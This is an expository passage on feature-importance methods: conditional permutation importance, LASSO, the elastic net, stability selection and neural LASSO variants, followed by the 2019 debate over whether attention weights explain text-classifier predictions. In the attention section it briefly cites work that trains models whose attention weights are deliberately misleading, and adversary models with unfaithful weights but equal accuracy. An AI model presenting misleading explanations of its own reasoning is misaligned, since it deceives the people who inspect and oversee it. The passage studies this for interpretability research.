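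Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, point out that adding shuffled residuals can still push values out of range. With two columns between 0 and 1 and a correlation of 0.95, some of the new points fell outside the square. Their remedy adds a conversion before and after:

1. Convert each column to a normal scale by replacing every value with the value at the same quantile of a standard normal distribution.
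2. Predict the converted column from the other converted columns, and compute the residuals.
3. Shuffle the residuals and add them back to the predictions.
4. Convert the results back to the original scale.

The new values always stay within the column's original range. If the columns have a Gaussian copula, meaning they are jointly normal after step 1, the altered rows have exactly the same distribution as the real ones. With other kinds of dependence, the two distributions may differ.

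Borgonovo and colleagues reran the ten-column simulation with this method. They calculated that, in the true model with a correlation of 0.9, x1 and x2 each have a conditional importance of 0.033, compared with 0.167 when the columns are independent. With unrestricted shuffles, the linear regression and the neural network gave scores close to 0.167, and the random forest gave higher scores. With restricted shuffles, the regression and the network gave scores close to 0.033, and the forest's scores varied more.

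The neural network did better here than in Hooker and Mentch's study. Its error on new rows was about 0.01, the variance of the noise, so it had learned the rule almost perfectly and apparently continued it correctly into the empty corners. The forest's error was 0.12. This suggests that the harm from extrapolation depends on how well a particular model has learned the rule and is not a fixed property of neural networks.

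A much larger effect appeared in the Boston housing data, which has 506 rows and 13 features for predicting house prices. The model, a linear regression with products of every pair of features, explained 92% of the variance on test data. Shuffling ZN, the share of land zoned for large plots, raised the squared error by about 220. The variance of the prices is only 84, so the shuffled model was far worse than guessing the average price for every house. Products of two features can become very large when shuffling combines values that would not normally occur together. With restricted shuffles, the importance of ZN fell to 0.72, and the property tax rate and access to highways became the top features.

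The forest's scores changed much less on these data, although the forest was the most affected model in the simulation. The same paper also tests knockoffs, another way of generating new values, with the same conversion to a normal scale. Knockoffs gave ZN a score of 54. The two methods have the same theoretical guarantee, but their scores for ZN differ by a factor of 75 on this small, much-studied table, so the guarantee's assumption probably does not hold there.

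*TRIP* (Foote and Krizanc, 2025) offers a test of whether a random forest's permutation importance is trustworthy, which an analyst can run before turning to a method that needs more compute. The test measures how far a shuffled row lies from the training rows that share its leaves, since those rows determine the prediction. Some distance is normal even when the shuffled column is independent of the others, so the analyst adds a column of random numbers before training and uses it as a baseline. If shuffling a real column produces larger distances than shuffling the random one, beyond what chance would explain, the forest is extrapolating.

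In simulated tables of 500 rows, the target was the sum of eight columns plus noise. When two columns had a correlation of 0.75, permutation importance was much higher than conditional importance for both, and their p-values were between 0.0001 and 0.0002. The median p-value of each independent column was well above 0.5. The test also detected two columns that were the sine and cosine of the same angle, which are uncorrelated although each almost determines the other. When six columns formed two groups with a correlation of 0.75 within each group, permutation importance ranked the two independent columns last, whereas conditional importance ranked them first. With a correlation of 0.25, the scores were hardly inflated and the p-values were unremarkable.

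The test fails in wide tables. With 50 to 150 rows and up to 250 columns, all rows are about equally far apart, so the test stops flagging correlated columns. Foote and Krizanc suggest first combining the columns into a few groups, but the scores then measure the importance of groups rather than individual columns. The distances between rows also depend on units, so a column with large numbers can dominate them unless the analyst puts all columns on the same scale.

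Foote and Krizanc treat the conditional score as correct when they judge permutation importance. Borgonovo and colleagues do the same, and their ground truth of 0.033 is the conditional importance under the true model. Shuffling the column without restriction under the true model would give 0.167 whatever the correlation, with no extrapolation error, because the true model is correct for all inputs.

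### Whether conditional scores underestimate near copies

Zhu and Apley (2025), in *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects*, reject the conditional score as the standard. They consider the linear model b1·X1 + b2·X2 + b3·X3, where every column has variance 1, X1 and X2 have correlation ρ, and X3 is independent. The conditional importance of X1 is proportional to b1²·(1 − ρ²), which goes to zero as the correlation approaches 1, so X3 could rank first even if its coefficient is tiny. But raising X1 by one unit with the other columns held fixed always changes the prediction by b1. They therefore think a score meant to explain the model should depend on b1 and not on ρ.

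The argument is strongest when the correlation might not last. Suppose a factory has always raised temperature and pressure together, and an engineer now plans to control them separately. Leave-one-out importance would be low for both, because either one can stand in for the other in the old records, so it would be a poor guide to how much the new settings will change the predictions. If the correlation is permanent and the question is whether to keep paying for both sensors, the low scores are the relevant ones.

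Zhu and Apley build an importance score from accumulated local effects, aiming to avoid both extrapolation and shrinkage. The method divides a column's range into narrow intervals. For each row, it moves the column's value from the lower to the upper edge of its interval and records how much the prediction changes. The altered rows stay close to real ones. The method then adds up these changes from one interval to the next to produce a set of curves showing how the prediction varies with the column. The importance is the variance of these curves.

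If a column enters the model as a separate term, its score is the variance of that term. Under the true rule of the five-column example, X1 would score 1 and X2 would score 0, whatever their correlation. In experiments, these scores ranked columns much as permutation importance did when the model extrapolated well. When it extrapolated badly, they came closer to the known truth than permutation importance did. They were also much faster to compute.

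However, this kind of ranking depends heavily on how the small changes are turned into a score. Borgonovo and colleagues built two scores from accumulated local effects. In the ten-column simulation, one was far from their ground truth in both values and ranking, and its values change with the number of intervals. The other ranked x1 and x2 equally with x3, x4 and x5, as the coefficients do.

Scores from accumulated local effects also don't use the target. They measure how much a column moves the predictions, whether or not it moves them closer to the truth, so a column that the model has overfitted can score high. Permutation importance on held-out rows would give such a column a score around zero or below. The new score also doesn't determine which of two equally good models to choose. For the model that splits its weight between X1 and X2, each column's term has a variance of 0.25, so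 both would score 0.25.

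## LASSO: a short equation from prostate-cancer data

LASSO (least absolute shrinkage and selection operator) selects columns while it fits a linear regression, whereas permutation importance scores columns after fitting. *Regression Shrinkage and Selection via the Lasso* (Tibshirani, 1996) introduced LASSO and illustrated it with data on men about to have their cancerous prostates removed.

The target is the logarithm of the level of prostate-specific antigen (PSA), a blood protein that doctors measure to detect prostate cancer. The features are eight clinical measurements. Tibshirani scaled each feature to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, then compared least squares, subset selection and LASSO. Least squares minimises the squared error using all eight features. Subset selection looks for a small group of features that does nearly as well and fits least squares to that group alone.

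| Measurement | Least squares | Subset selection | LASSO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer volume (log) | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.56 |
| Prostate weight (log) | 0.23 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| Age | −0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| Benign enlargement (log) | 0.16 | 0 | 0 |
| Invasion of the seminal vesicles | 0.32 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Penetration of the prostate's capsule (log) | −0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| Gleason score (how abnormal the tumour cells look) | 0.03 | 0 | 0 |
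| Percentage of Gleason scores of 4 or 5 | 0.13 | 0 | 0 |

The LASSO column amounts to a short equation:

log PSA = 2.48 + 0.56·(cancer volume) + 0.10·(prostate weight) + 0.16·(seminal vesicle invasion)

Subset selection kept the same three measurements. Tibshirani objects that it either keeps or drops each measurement, so a small change in the data can produce a very different model. LASSO's choice is also uncertain. When he refitted it to 200 bootstrap samples of the data, the middle 90% of the coefficients included zero for every measurement except cancer volume and seminal vesicle invasion. The evidence for prostate weight is therefore weaker than the equation suggests.

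### Why some coefficients are exactly zero

LASSO chooses the intercept b₀ and the coefficients bⱼ that minimise

(1/2n) · Σᵢ (yᵢ − b₀ − Σⱼ bⱼ·xᵢⱼ)² + λ · Σⱼ |bⱼ|

The first term is half the mean squared error. The second is a penalty on the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients, and λ sets its strength. Tibshirani wrote the same problem as minimizing the squared error with a limit on that sum. In the table, the absolute values of the coefficients add up to 1.86 for least squares and 0.82 for LASSO, or 44% as much.

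The effect of the penalty is easiest to see with a single column x that has mean 0 and variance 1, and a target with mean 0. Let c be the average of x·y, which is also the least-squares coefficient. Multiplying out the square leaves a constant plus

½·b² − c·b + λ·|b|

For positive b, the slope of this expression is b − c + λ. It is zero at b = c − λ, which is positive only if c is greater than λ. For negative b, the same argument gives b = c + λ, provided that c is less than −λ. If c lies between −λ and λ, the expression rises on both sides of zero, so its lowest point is exactly b = 0. The three cases combine into one rule, called soft-thresholding:

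b = sign(c) · max(|c| − λ, 0)

Ridge regression, an older method, penalises the squares of the coefficients instead. With a penalty of ½·λ·b², the minimum is at b = c/(1 + λ), which is zero only if c is zero. The squared penalty is almost flat near zero, so it cannot outweigh even a tiny improvement in fit. The absolute-value penalty can outweigh a small improvement because its slope stays at λ all the way down to zero.

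If the columns are uncorrelated, LASSO soft-thresholds each coefficient separately. The prostate measurements are correlated, but this rule still comes close to the LASSO fit. Subtracting 0.15 from the size of every least-squares coefficient, stopping at zero, gives 0.54 for cancer volume, 0.08 for prostate weight, 0.17 for seminal vesicle invasion, 0.01 for benign enlargement and zero for the rest.

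### The strength of the penalty and the scale of the columns

Analysts usually choose λ by cross-validation, taking the value with the lowest average error on rows left out of the fit. Tibshirani's version leaves out a fifth of the rows at a time, but for the prostate equation he used generalised cross-validation, a formula that approximates this error without refitting.

The measurements LASSO keeps depend on which rows it is fitted to. Zou and Hastie (2005), in *Regularization and variable selection via the elastic net*, set aside 30 of the men as a test group and fitted LASSO to the other 67, choosing λ by tenfold cross-validation. It kept five measurements instead of three, adding benign enlargement and the percentage of high Gleason scores. Its mean squared error on the test group was 0.50, against 0.59 for least squares, but the standard errors were 0.16 and 0.18, so the test group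 is too small for us to conclude much from the difference.

The columns also have to be on one scale before the fit. A man's age in months is 12 times his age in years, so the coefficient for months is one twelfth as large and incurs one twelfth of the penalty. Without standardisation, age could stay in the equation under a penalty 12 times as strong because someone recorded it in months.

Once the columns are standardised, each coefficient is the change in the prediction when its column rises by one standard deviation and the others stay fixed. This makes the coefficients comparable, but it makes them depend on how much each column varies in the sample. A yes-or-no feature present in 2% of the rows has a standard deviation of 0.14, so even if its presence raises the target by 2 units, its standardised coefficient is only 0.28. The penalty also shrinks all the coefficients, so LASSO underestimates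 the effects of the columns it keeps.

### The LASSO scores of the five-column example

In a LASSO solution with several columns, every column with a nonzero coefficient has a covariance of exactly λ or −λ with the model's errors, and every column with a zero coefficient has a covariance with them of at most λ in absolute value.

In the five-column example, where Y = X1 + X3·X4 + noise, LASSO with any λ below 1 gives X1 a coefficient of 1 − λ and the other four columns zero. The model's errors are then λ·X1 + X3·X4 + noise. Their covariance with X1 is λ, as required for a selected column. Their covariance with X2 is 0.9·λ, just under the limit of λ for an unselected column, and with X3, X4 and X5 it is zero.

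LASSO therefore assigns X2 no importance, although X2 has a correlation of 0.45 with the target. Here it behaves like a measure of conditional association. But like any linear regression on these five columns, it misses X3 and X4. If the analyst adds the product X3·X4 as a sixth column, that column also gets a coefficient of 1 − λ. *Selective Inference in Growth Curve Models* (2026) points out that LASSO handles interactions only if the analyst specifies them in advance.

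These scores assume unlimited data. By a rough calculation for 200 rows and λ = 0.3, X5 would get a nonzero coefficient in about one sample in sixty, and X2 in about three in ten. X2 is so close to the limit that a small chance variation in the data can push it over. A smaller λ would give both columns nonzero coefficients more often.

### When LASSO picks the wrong columns

In some tables, even unlimited data do not lead LASSO to the right columns. Zhao and Yu (2006), in *On Model Selection Consistency of Lasso*, worked out when this happens. Take an irrelevant column, meaning one whose true coefficient is zero, and predict it from the relevant columns by linear regression. Call the coefficients of that regression a₁, a₂ and so on, and the true coefficients of the relevant columns β₁, β₂ and so on. The irrepresentable condition requires, for every irrelevant column,

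| a₁·sign(β₁) + a₂·sign(β₂) + … | < 1

where sign(β) is +1 or −1. Zhao and Yu proved that if the condition holds, and λ shrinks at a suitable rate, the probability of selecting exactly the right columns approaches 1 as rows accumulate. If the sum exceeds 1 for some irrelevant column, no choice of λ achieves this.

Their simplest example has two independent relevant columns, here called A and B, and an irrelevant column C that mixes them:

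C = ⅔·A + ⅔·B + ⅓·e

where e is random and all the columns have variance 1. The target is a weighted sum of A and B plus noise. If the true coefficients are −2 and 3, the sum is −⅔ + ⅔ = 0 and the condition holds. If they are 2 and 3, the sum is 4/3 and it fails. Zhao and Yu simulated both cases with 1,000 rows. In the first, a suitable λ removed C. In the second, C was the first column to enter the model and never left it.

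The penalty explains the difference. One unit of C can replace two-thirds of a unit each of A and B. If both true coefficients are positive, this swap takes 4/3 off the sum of absolute coefficients and adds only 1, so it lowers the penalty. With coefficients of −2 and 3, the swap shrinks B's coefficient but makes A's more negative by the same amount, so adding C raises the penalty by 1.

For coefficients of 2 and 3, unlimited data and any λ below ⅔, the exact solution is

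A: 2 − 3λ, B: 3 − 3λ, C: 3λ

With λ = 0.1, this gives 1.7, 2.7 and 0.3. As λ shrinks, the coefficients approach their true values and the predictions become accurate, but C's coefficient reaches zero only when there is no penalty. A LASSO model can therefore predict well and still include the wrong columns.

With only one relevant column, the condition always holds unless an irrelevant column is a perfect copy. The near copy X2 has a sum of 0.9, so in principle enough data would remove it. The condition is harder to meet with more relevant columns. When Zhao and Yu drew random correlation matrices, it held in 83% of draws with 32 columns and 4 relevant ones, but in only 20% with 256 columns and 32 relevant ones. When half of 32 columns were relevant, it held in 1%. These matrices are a hard test because they contain many strong accidental correlations. The condition always holds in some milder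 designs, such as one where the correlation between two columns falls steadily with the distance between them.

An analyst usually can't check the irrepresentable condition, because it depends on which columns are relevant, and that is what the analyst wants to find out. The condition is guaranteed to hold if all correlations between columns are small enough, but with five relevant columns this guarantee requires them to be below 1/9. *High-Dimensional Data with Measurement Error* (2026) still uses the condition to determine when LASSO selects the right columns.

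### Near copies, wide tables and the elastic net

If two columns are identical, LASSO has no unique solution. If their coefficients should total 0.6, splits of 0.6 and 0, 0.3 and 0.3, or 0 and 0.6 all give the same predictions and the same penalty. If the columns are nearly identical, small random variations in the data determine which one gets the coefficient, so the choice can change from sample to sample. *Accept-Reject Lasso* (2025) argues that keeping one representative of a group is reasonable if its members really are correlated, but harmful if the correlation arose by chance in the sample, because LASSO may then drop a column that carries its own information.

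Except by coincidence, LASSO also cannot select more columns than the table has rows. Each selected column's covariance with the errors must equal λ or −λ, which gives one equation per column. A table with n rows has only n errors, which generally cannot satisfy more than n such equations. In the leukaemia data, with 38 patients, LASSO can therefore select at most 38 genes, however many are relevant.

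Zou and Hastie designed the elastic net to remove both limits. It adds a ridge penalty to the LASSO penalty,

½ · (mean squared error) + λ · Σ|bⱼ| + ½ · λ₂ · Σbⱼ²

and then multiplies the resulting coefficients by 1 + λ₂, to undo the extra shrinkage. For the two identical columns, the squares add up to 0.36 if one column takes everything and to 0.18 if both get 0.3, so the elastic net divides the coefficient equally. Highly correlated columns get similar coefficients for the same reason.

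Zou and Hastie proved that the elastic net is equivalent to LASSO with every correlation between columns divided by 1 + λ₂, so the elastic net's scores for the five-column example are easy to calculate. The table uses λ = 0.1 and unlimited data.

| Column | LASSO | Elastic net, λ₂ = 1 | Elastic net, very large λ₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| X1 | 0.90 | 0.68 | 0.90 |
| X2 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| X3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
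| X4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| X5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| X3·X4, if added | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

As λ₂ grows, the correlations between columns have less effect, and each column's coefficient approaches its one-column slope minus λ. The elastic net thus moves from conditional toward marginal association. This helps an analyst who wants a whole group of related genes, but it also raises the score of X2.

The prostate data show the same shift. Cross-validation on the 67 men gave λ₂ = 1000, which in effect scores each column separately. The elastic net selected capsular penetration, one of the five measurements most strongly correlated with PSA, although its least-squares coefficient in Tibshirani's table is negative. The elastic net's test error was 0.38, about 24% below LASSO's, but the test group had only 30 men.

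On the leukaemia data, Zou and Hastie coded the two types as 0 and 1 and classified a patient by whether the prediction exceeded 0.5. To save time, they first kept the 1,000 genes that differed most between the types, repeating this step inside each round of cross-validation. The elastic net selected 45 genes, more than LASSO could have, and classified all 34 new patients correctly. The four competing methods used 21 to 50 genes and made one to four errors. This is weak evidence that the elastic net predicts better, because there were few patients and, in cross-validation on the first 38, it made three errors while three of the four competitors made two.

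### Stability selection

With a value of λ that predicts well, LASSO often selects too many features. Meinshausen and Bühlmann (2008) showed this in *Stability Selection*, using 115 samples of the bacterium *Bacillus subtilis*, with the activity of 4,088 genes as features and the rate of vitamin B2 production as the target. They chose six genes at random from the 200 most strongly associated with the target and shuffled all the others among the samples, so that only the six could be relevant. LASSO with a cross-validated λ selected 14 of the shuffled genes.

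Stability selection replaces the single fit with many:

1. Draw half of the rows at random, without replacement.
2. Run LASSO on them for a range of λ values, and record which columns it selects at each value.
3. Repeat this about 100 times, and compute how often LASSO selected each column at each λ.
4. Keep the columns whose highest selection frequency reaches a threshold, typically between 0.6 and 0.9.

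When columns outnumber rows, this takes about three times as long as tenfold cross-validation. On the bacterial data, selection frequency clearly distinguished at least four of the six intact genes, while the size of the LASSO coefficients distinguished three.

The method also comes with a limit on false selections. If the half-samples select q columns on average, out of p, and the threshold is π, the expected number of irrelevant columns that pass is at most

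q² / ((2π − 1) · p)

With 4,088 genes and a threshold of 0.9, an analyst who wants at most one false selection can let LASSO select about 57 genes from each half-sample. The proof assumes that LASSO does no worse than random guessing and that the irrelevant columns are statistically interchangeable. A near copy breaks the second assumption, since LASSO selects X2 far more often than X5. *Variable selection with error control* (2011) avoids this assumption by limiting the number of selected columns that LASSO would rarely choose, whether or not they are relevant, rather than the number of irrelevant columns. It splits the rows into pairs of complementary halves.

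Near copies cause a second problem because LASSO can divide its selections between them. If LASSO picks one of two copies in half of the samples and the other in the rest, each has a frequency of about 0.5, and neither passes a threshold of 0.6. As a remedy, Meinshausen and Bühlmann mention counting how often LASSO selects at least one column from a group.

They also proposed a randomised LASSO, which raises the penalty on randomly chosen columns in each run. With it, all six intact genes ranked above every shuffled one. The case of A, B and C shows why this helps when the irrepresentable condition fails. Suppose the data are unlimited, λ is small, and each column's penalty has an even chance of being multiplied by five. C enters the model only if it adds less penalty than it removes by shrinking the coefficients of A and B. It stays out whenever its own penalty is raised and at most one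 of the other two is, which happens in three of the eight equally likely combinations. A and B are always in the model, so a threshold of 0.9 keeps them and drops C.

Other work from 2025 and 2026 also deals with correlated columns:

- Nouraie, Zhu and Muller (2025), in *A Stable Lasso*, give each column its own penalty, based on a ranking of the columns' predictive power that takes their correlations into account.
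- *Stability Selection via Variable Decorrelation* (2025) transforms the columns so that they no longer correlate, which makes the irrepresentable condition hold. The proof requires an ordering that puts the relevant columns ahead of the irrelevant ones they correlate with, so the analyst already needs a good guess at the answer.
- *2D Stability Selection* (2026) adds random noise to the columns before each fit. In a test with ten irrelevant columns and a sum of 1.153 in the irrepresentable condition, LASSO selected those columns in 47% of the half-samples on average. With noise of standard deviation 0.75, the figure was at most 4%. The relevant columns with weak effects still ranked above them, at 29% on average.

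Adding noise would not help with A, B and C when the coefficients are 2 and 3. In that case, C has the strongest individual relation with the target, and noise weakens the links between columns but leaves C's relation the strongest.

The guided LASSO of Chatterjee and colleagues never gives a column a coefficient whose sign is opposite to that column's slope when fitted alone. It finds the right columns under conditions that differ from the irrepresentable condition. *Univariate-Guided Sparse Regression for Biobank-Scale High-Dimensional Omics Data* (2025) applied it to large sets of molecular measurements. For coronary heart disease, it selected fewer than half as many columns as LASSO, and the test errors differed by 0.001.

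### LASSO for neural networks

A neural network has no single coefficient per feature, because each feature feeds many units in the first hidden layer. Setting individual weights to zero therefore rarely removes a feature altogether. Lemhadri, Ruan and colleagues (2019), in *LassoNet*, solve this by adding a linear model alongside the network:

f(x) = Σⱼ θⱼ·xⱼ + g(x)

Here g is an ordinary network and θⱼ is the linear coefficient of feature j. Training minimises

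loss + λ · Σⱼ |θⱼ|, subject to |Wⱼₖ| ≤ M·|θⱼ| for every feature j and hidden unit k

where Wⱼₖ is the weight from feature j to unit k of the first hidden layer. If θⱼ is zero, all the weights from feature j have to be zero too, and the feature drops out of the whole model. M controls how much the network can use a feature beyond its linear effect. With M = 0 the method is LASSO, and as M grows without limit it becomes an ordinary network.

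LassoNet can keep X3 and X4 without a product column. Neither has a linear effect, but small nonzero values of θ₃ and θ₄ let both columns into the hidden units. The network can then approximate their product and cancel the unwanted linear terms. Adding only one of the two does not improve the model, so a search that starts from an empty model could miss the pair. Lemhadri and colleagues instead start with a fully trained network and raise λ step by step, which they found gives lower test errors than starting from a sparse model.

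The method was tested on the Boston housing data, with 13 columns of random numbers added to the 13 real features. The test error was lowest with 13 features selected, 12 of them real.

Cherepanova, Levin and colleagues (2023), in *A Performance-Driven Benchmark for Feature Selection in Tabular Deep Learning*, penalise gradients instead of weights. Their method, Deep Lasso, adds to the loss L a penalty proportional to

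Σⱼ √( Σᵢ (∂L/∂xᵢⱼ)² )

The derivative ∂L/∂xᵢⱼ measures how much the loss changes when the value of feature j in row i changes slightly. After training, the term for feature j is its importance score. In a linear regression, the derivatives of the prediction are the coefficients, so penalising them in this way gives LASSO.

Deep Lasso also works without a product column. If a network has learned the rule in the five-column example exactly, the derivative of its prediction with respect to X3 is X4, which is always +1 or −1. The derivative with respect to X1 is always 1. X1, X3 and X4 therefore get equal scores, and X2 and X5 get zero.

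*Adversarial LassoNet* (2026) builds on LassoNet and aims to make the selected features more reproducible, on the assumption that small changes to the inputs affect misleading features more than real ones. *Differentiable Sparsity via D-Gating* (2025) drops LassoNet's linear model and multiplies the first-layer weights of each feature by trainable factors called gates. On six data sets with the same network architecture, the three- and four-gate versions did better than LassoNet at almost every number of selected features, but the two-gate version was often worse.

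## Attention weights in text classifiers

A text classifier with attention computes a new set of weights for every text as part of its prediction. LASSO gives each column one coefficient for the whole table, whereas a classifier of film reviews may give the word "dull" a weight of 0.4 in one review and 0.02 in the next. Attention weights require no extra computation and resemble importance scores, since they are positive and add up to 1. Researchers in language processing therefore often coloured the words of a text by weight and presented the picture as the reason for the prediction. In 2019 several of them tested whether the weights did explain predictions.

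### How an attention layer works

A neural network represents each token as a vector, a list of numbers. An attention layer computes a new vector for a token in four steps:

1. Multiply every token's vector by three learned matrices, which gives each token a query, a key and a value.
2. Take the dot product of the token's query with the key of every token in the text, and divide by √d, where d is the length of the query. This gives one score per token.
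3. Apply the softmax function, which raises e to the power of each score and divides by the sum of the results. These are the attention weights.
4. Multiply each token's value by its weight and add up the products.

For all tokens at once, the formula is

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(Q·Kᵀ / √d) · V

where the rows of Q, K and V are the queries, keys and values. Many classifiers add a special classification token to the text and base the prediction on its final vector. Simpler ones have a single attention layer and use one learned vector in place of the queries.

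Suppose three tokens have scores of 1.95, 0.69 and 0. Raising e to these powers gives about 7, 2 and 1, so the weights are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. For simplicity, let each token's value be a single number that measures the evidence that a review is positive.

| Token | Weight | Value | Weight × value |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.07 |
| Second | 0.2 | 1 | 0.20 |
| Third | 0.1 | 5 | 0.50 |

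The output is 0.77, and the token with the smallest attention weight supplies 65% of it. Ranking the tokens by contribution reverses their ranking by weight. Unstandardised regression coefficients have the same problem.

### Heads, layers and the bypass

Attention weights are harder to interpret in real models. A transformer, the network type behind today's language models, runs several attention calculations, called heads, side by side in each layer. Each head has its own matrices and weights. BERT, a widely used text model from 2018, has 144 heads. In *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, Kadem and Zheng (2026) review experiments that switched off heads one at a time. Most of BERT's heads contributed little, and those with the highest average weights were not necessarily the most important. Kadem and Zheng also warn that if two heads do the same job, removing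 either one has little effect, while removing both has a large one. Leave-one-out importance has the same problem when columns are near copies of each other.

The layers are stacked, so the second layer averages vectors that the first has already mixed. A large weight on the position of "film" in the last layer may therefore apply to a vector that mostly contains information from other words. Each layer also adds its input to its output, so a token's own information reaches the next layer even if its attention weight is zero.

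Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, trained a six-layer transformer to predict whether the missing verb in a sentence such as "the key to the cabinets …" should be singular or plural. To measure each word's importance, they replaced the words one at a time with an "unknown" token and recorded the change in the probability of the correct answer. The classification token's attention weights had a rank correlation of 0.69 with these changes in the first layer, between −0.11 and 0.20 in layers two to five, and 0.29 in the last layer.

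### Different weights, same prediction

In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) used simpler models with a single attention layer. They tested them on seven two-class tasks, with texts including film reviews, news articles and hospital discharge summaries, and on question answering and judging whether one sentence follows from another. Their main model was a BiLSTM, a recurrent network that reads the text in both directions, so the vector for each word can depend on every other word. For comparison, they used a model that processes each word separately before the attention layer.

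"Attention is not Explanation" (Jain and Wallace, 2019) compares attention weights with two other scores for each word. The first is the gradient, which measures how much the prediction changes when the word's input changes slightly. The second is the change in the prediction when the word is deleted. The paper calls this leave-one-out, but the model is not retrained, so it differs from the leave-one-out importance used for tables. The paper measures agreement by Kendall's τ, the share of word pairs that two scores put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders.

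| Task | Attention and gradient, BiLSTM | Attention and gradient, separate words | Attention and deletion, BiLSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (IMDb) | 0.37 | 0.65–0.66 | 0.30–0.31 |
| Hockey or baseball posts | 0.08–0.13 | 0.65–0.66 | 0.05–0.14 |
| Chronic or acute anaemia | 0.42–0.43 | 0.81 | 0.42–0.44 |
| Questions about CNN articles | 0.20 | 0.48 | 0.16 |

A τ of 0.37 means that the two scores put about 68% of word pairs in the same order, compared with 50% by chance. Long texts contain many irrelevant words whose order is mostly noise, which could lower τ even if the scores agreed on the important words. Jain and Wallace acknowledge this but point out that the gradient and deletion scores agreed much better with each other on almost every task. The model that processes words separately also had much higher correlations on the same texts.

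They then changed only the attention weights in the trained BiLSTM. In one negative film review, the model gave a large weight to "waste" and predicted a probability of 0.01 that the review was positive. Randomly shuffling the weights among the words changed the prediction by a median of 0.006. The researchers also searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals while changing the output by at most 0.01. For this review, they found weights that emphasized "was" instead, and the prediction was still 0.01. In every data set, the new weights for many texts differed from the originals by nearly the maximum possible on the researchers' measure.

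The three-token example shows how this can happen. Weights of 0.26, 0.74 and 0 also give an output of 0.77, even though the second token now has the largest weight and the third has none. The average IMDb review has 179 tokens, and the classifier reduces them to one number, so a very wide range of weights leads to the same prediction.

The diabetes task was an exception. When the model predicted from a discharge summary that the patient had diabetes, changing the attention weights did change the prediction, probably because a few words in such summaries are very reliable signs of the disease.

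*Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations* (2019) objects that the trained model never produces the alternative weights found by searching, so nobody would see them as an explanation. The paper instead trains models whose real weights are misleading.

### Deleting the highest weights

In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) asked whether the weights at least rank the vectors that enter the attention layer by importance. They set some of the weights to zero, rescaled the others to add up to 1, and reran the rest of the classifier. They used questions sorted into ten topics and reviews from IMDb, Amazon and Yelp sorted into five or ten ratings.

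One of their models applies attention first to the words of each sentence and then to the sentences. Deleting the sentence with the highest weight changed the predicted class in 9% to 14% of the test texts, depending on the data set. Deleting a random sentence was much less likely to change the class, so the weights carry information. But in at least 84% of texts, neither deletion changed the class. The researchers suggest that the evidence is often spread over a document. For example, several sentences may each show that a question is about sports.

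They therefore deleted items one by one from the top of a ranking until the predicted class changed. A good ranking should need few deletions. Attention weights usually did better than a random order, but worse than ranking by the gradient of the model's decision with respect to each weight. In every model whose encoder mixes neighbouring or distant words, the texts where the gradient order needed fewer deletions than the attention order outnumbered the texts where it needed more by at least 1.6 to 1. Models without such an encoder needed far fewer deletions, and their attention order did about as well as the gradient order or better. Like the results for separate words, this suggests that much of the problem comes from the mixing before the attention layer.

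Rescaling the remaining weights after a deletion can change which token appears most important. In the three-token example, the output without the first token is (0.2 + 0.5)/0.3 = 2.33, a rise of 1.56, while deleting the third token lowers the output by only 0.47. By this test the first token matters most, as its weight suggests, because its large weight on a small value was holding the average down. Without rescaling, deleting the third token has the largest effect. Serrano and Smith rescaled because the shrunken output would otherwise be unlike anything the classifier had received in training. Shuffled rows in permutation importance raise the same concern.

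### The reply, and two meanings of explanation

In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) accepted the weak correlations that Jain and Wallace had found, but not their argument based on alternative weights. Jain and Wallace had chosen new weights separately for each text, without using the part of the model that computes them. Wiegreffe and Pinter ran four experiments with BiLSTM models on six of the two-class tasks.

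In "Attention is not not Explanation", Wiegreffe and Pinter first fixed all the attention weights to be equal. This hardly lowered performance on the two news tasks, but the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, fell from 0.902 to 0.879 on IMDb and from 0.775 to 0.706 on the diabetes task. If a model does as well with equal weights, the learned ones cannot explain much, so the paper left the news tasks out of its later tests.

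Next they trained the same model with eight random seeds. The attention weights stayed much the same for sentences from film reviews (the SST data) but varied a lot for patients without diabetes. That variation makes it less surprising that a search could find very different weights.

In the third test, the researchers used the weights to guide a simpler model that scores each word without context. In the fourth, they trained an adversary, a new BiLSTM meant to match the original's predictions with attention weights as different as possible. On all four tasks, an adversary had about the same F1 score as the original but very different weights. But when they used an adversary's weights to guide the simple model, the results were usually poor.

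| Weights that guide the simple model | Diabetes | Anaemia | SST | IMDb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple model | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| From the original BiLSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| From the adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original weights are therefore higher on words that are useful for the task. That usefulness depends on the words and the target, so it does not establish that the BiLSTM relied on those words. The IMDb adversary had an F1 score of 0.905, although its weights were a worse guide than equal weights. It could predict well because the vectors it averaged already contained information from the whole review. This is strong evidence that a model's real attention weights can be unfaithful without any loss of accuracy.

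The two sides also disagree about what an explanation has to do. Jain and Wallace think it should identify the inputs responsible for the prediction, and no one set of weights does so if very different weights give the same prediction. Wiegreffe and Pinter distinguish a faithful explanation, which reflects how the model reached its prediction, from a plausible one, which gives a person a sensible reason for it and need not be the only one. They agree with Jain and Wallace that the adversarial weights should make researchers cautious if they want the one faithful explanation.

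Only faithful explanations show what a model relies on. An attention heatmap that highlights "waste" in a bad review may be plausible because a human reader would pick the same word, even if the model would have made the same prediction without it.

### Intervention tests in 2026

Most of the 2019 experiments used recurrent networks. Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, tested transformer language models with up to 3.2 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. They suspected that articles, prepositions and punctuation help a model keep track of earlier text, and tested whether giving these tokens more attention would be useful. They increased the attention by adding a constant to the tokens' scores before the softmax, in every layer and head.

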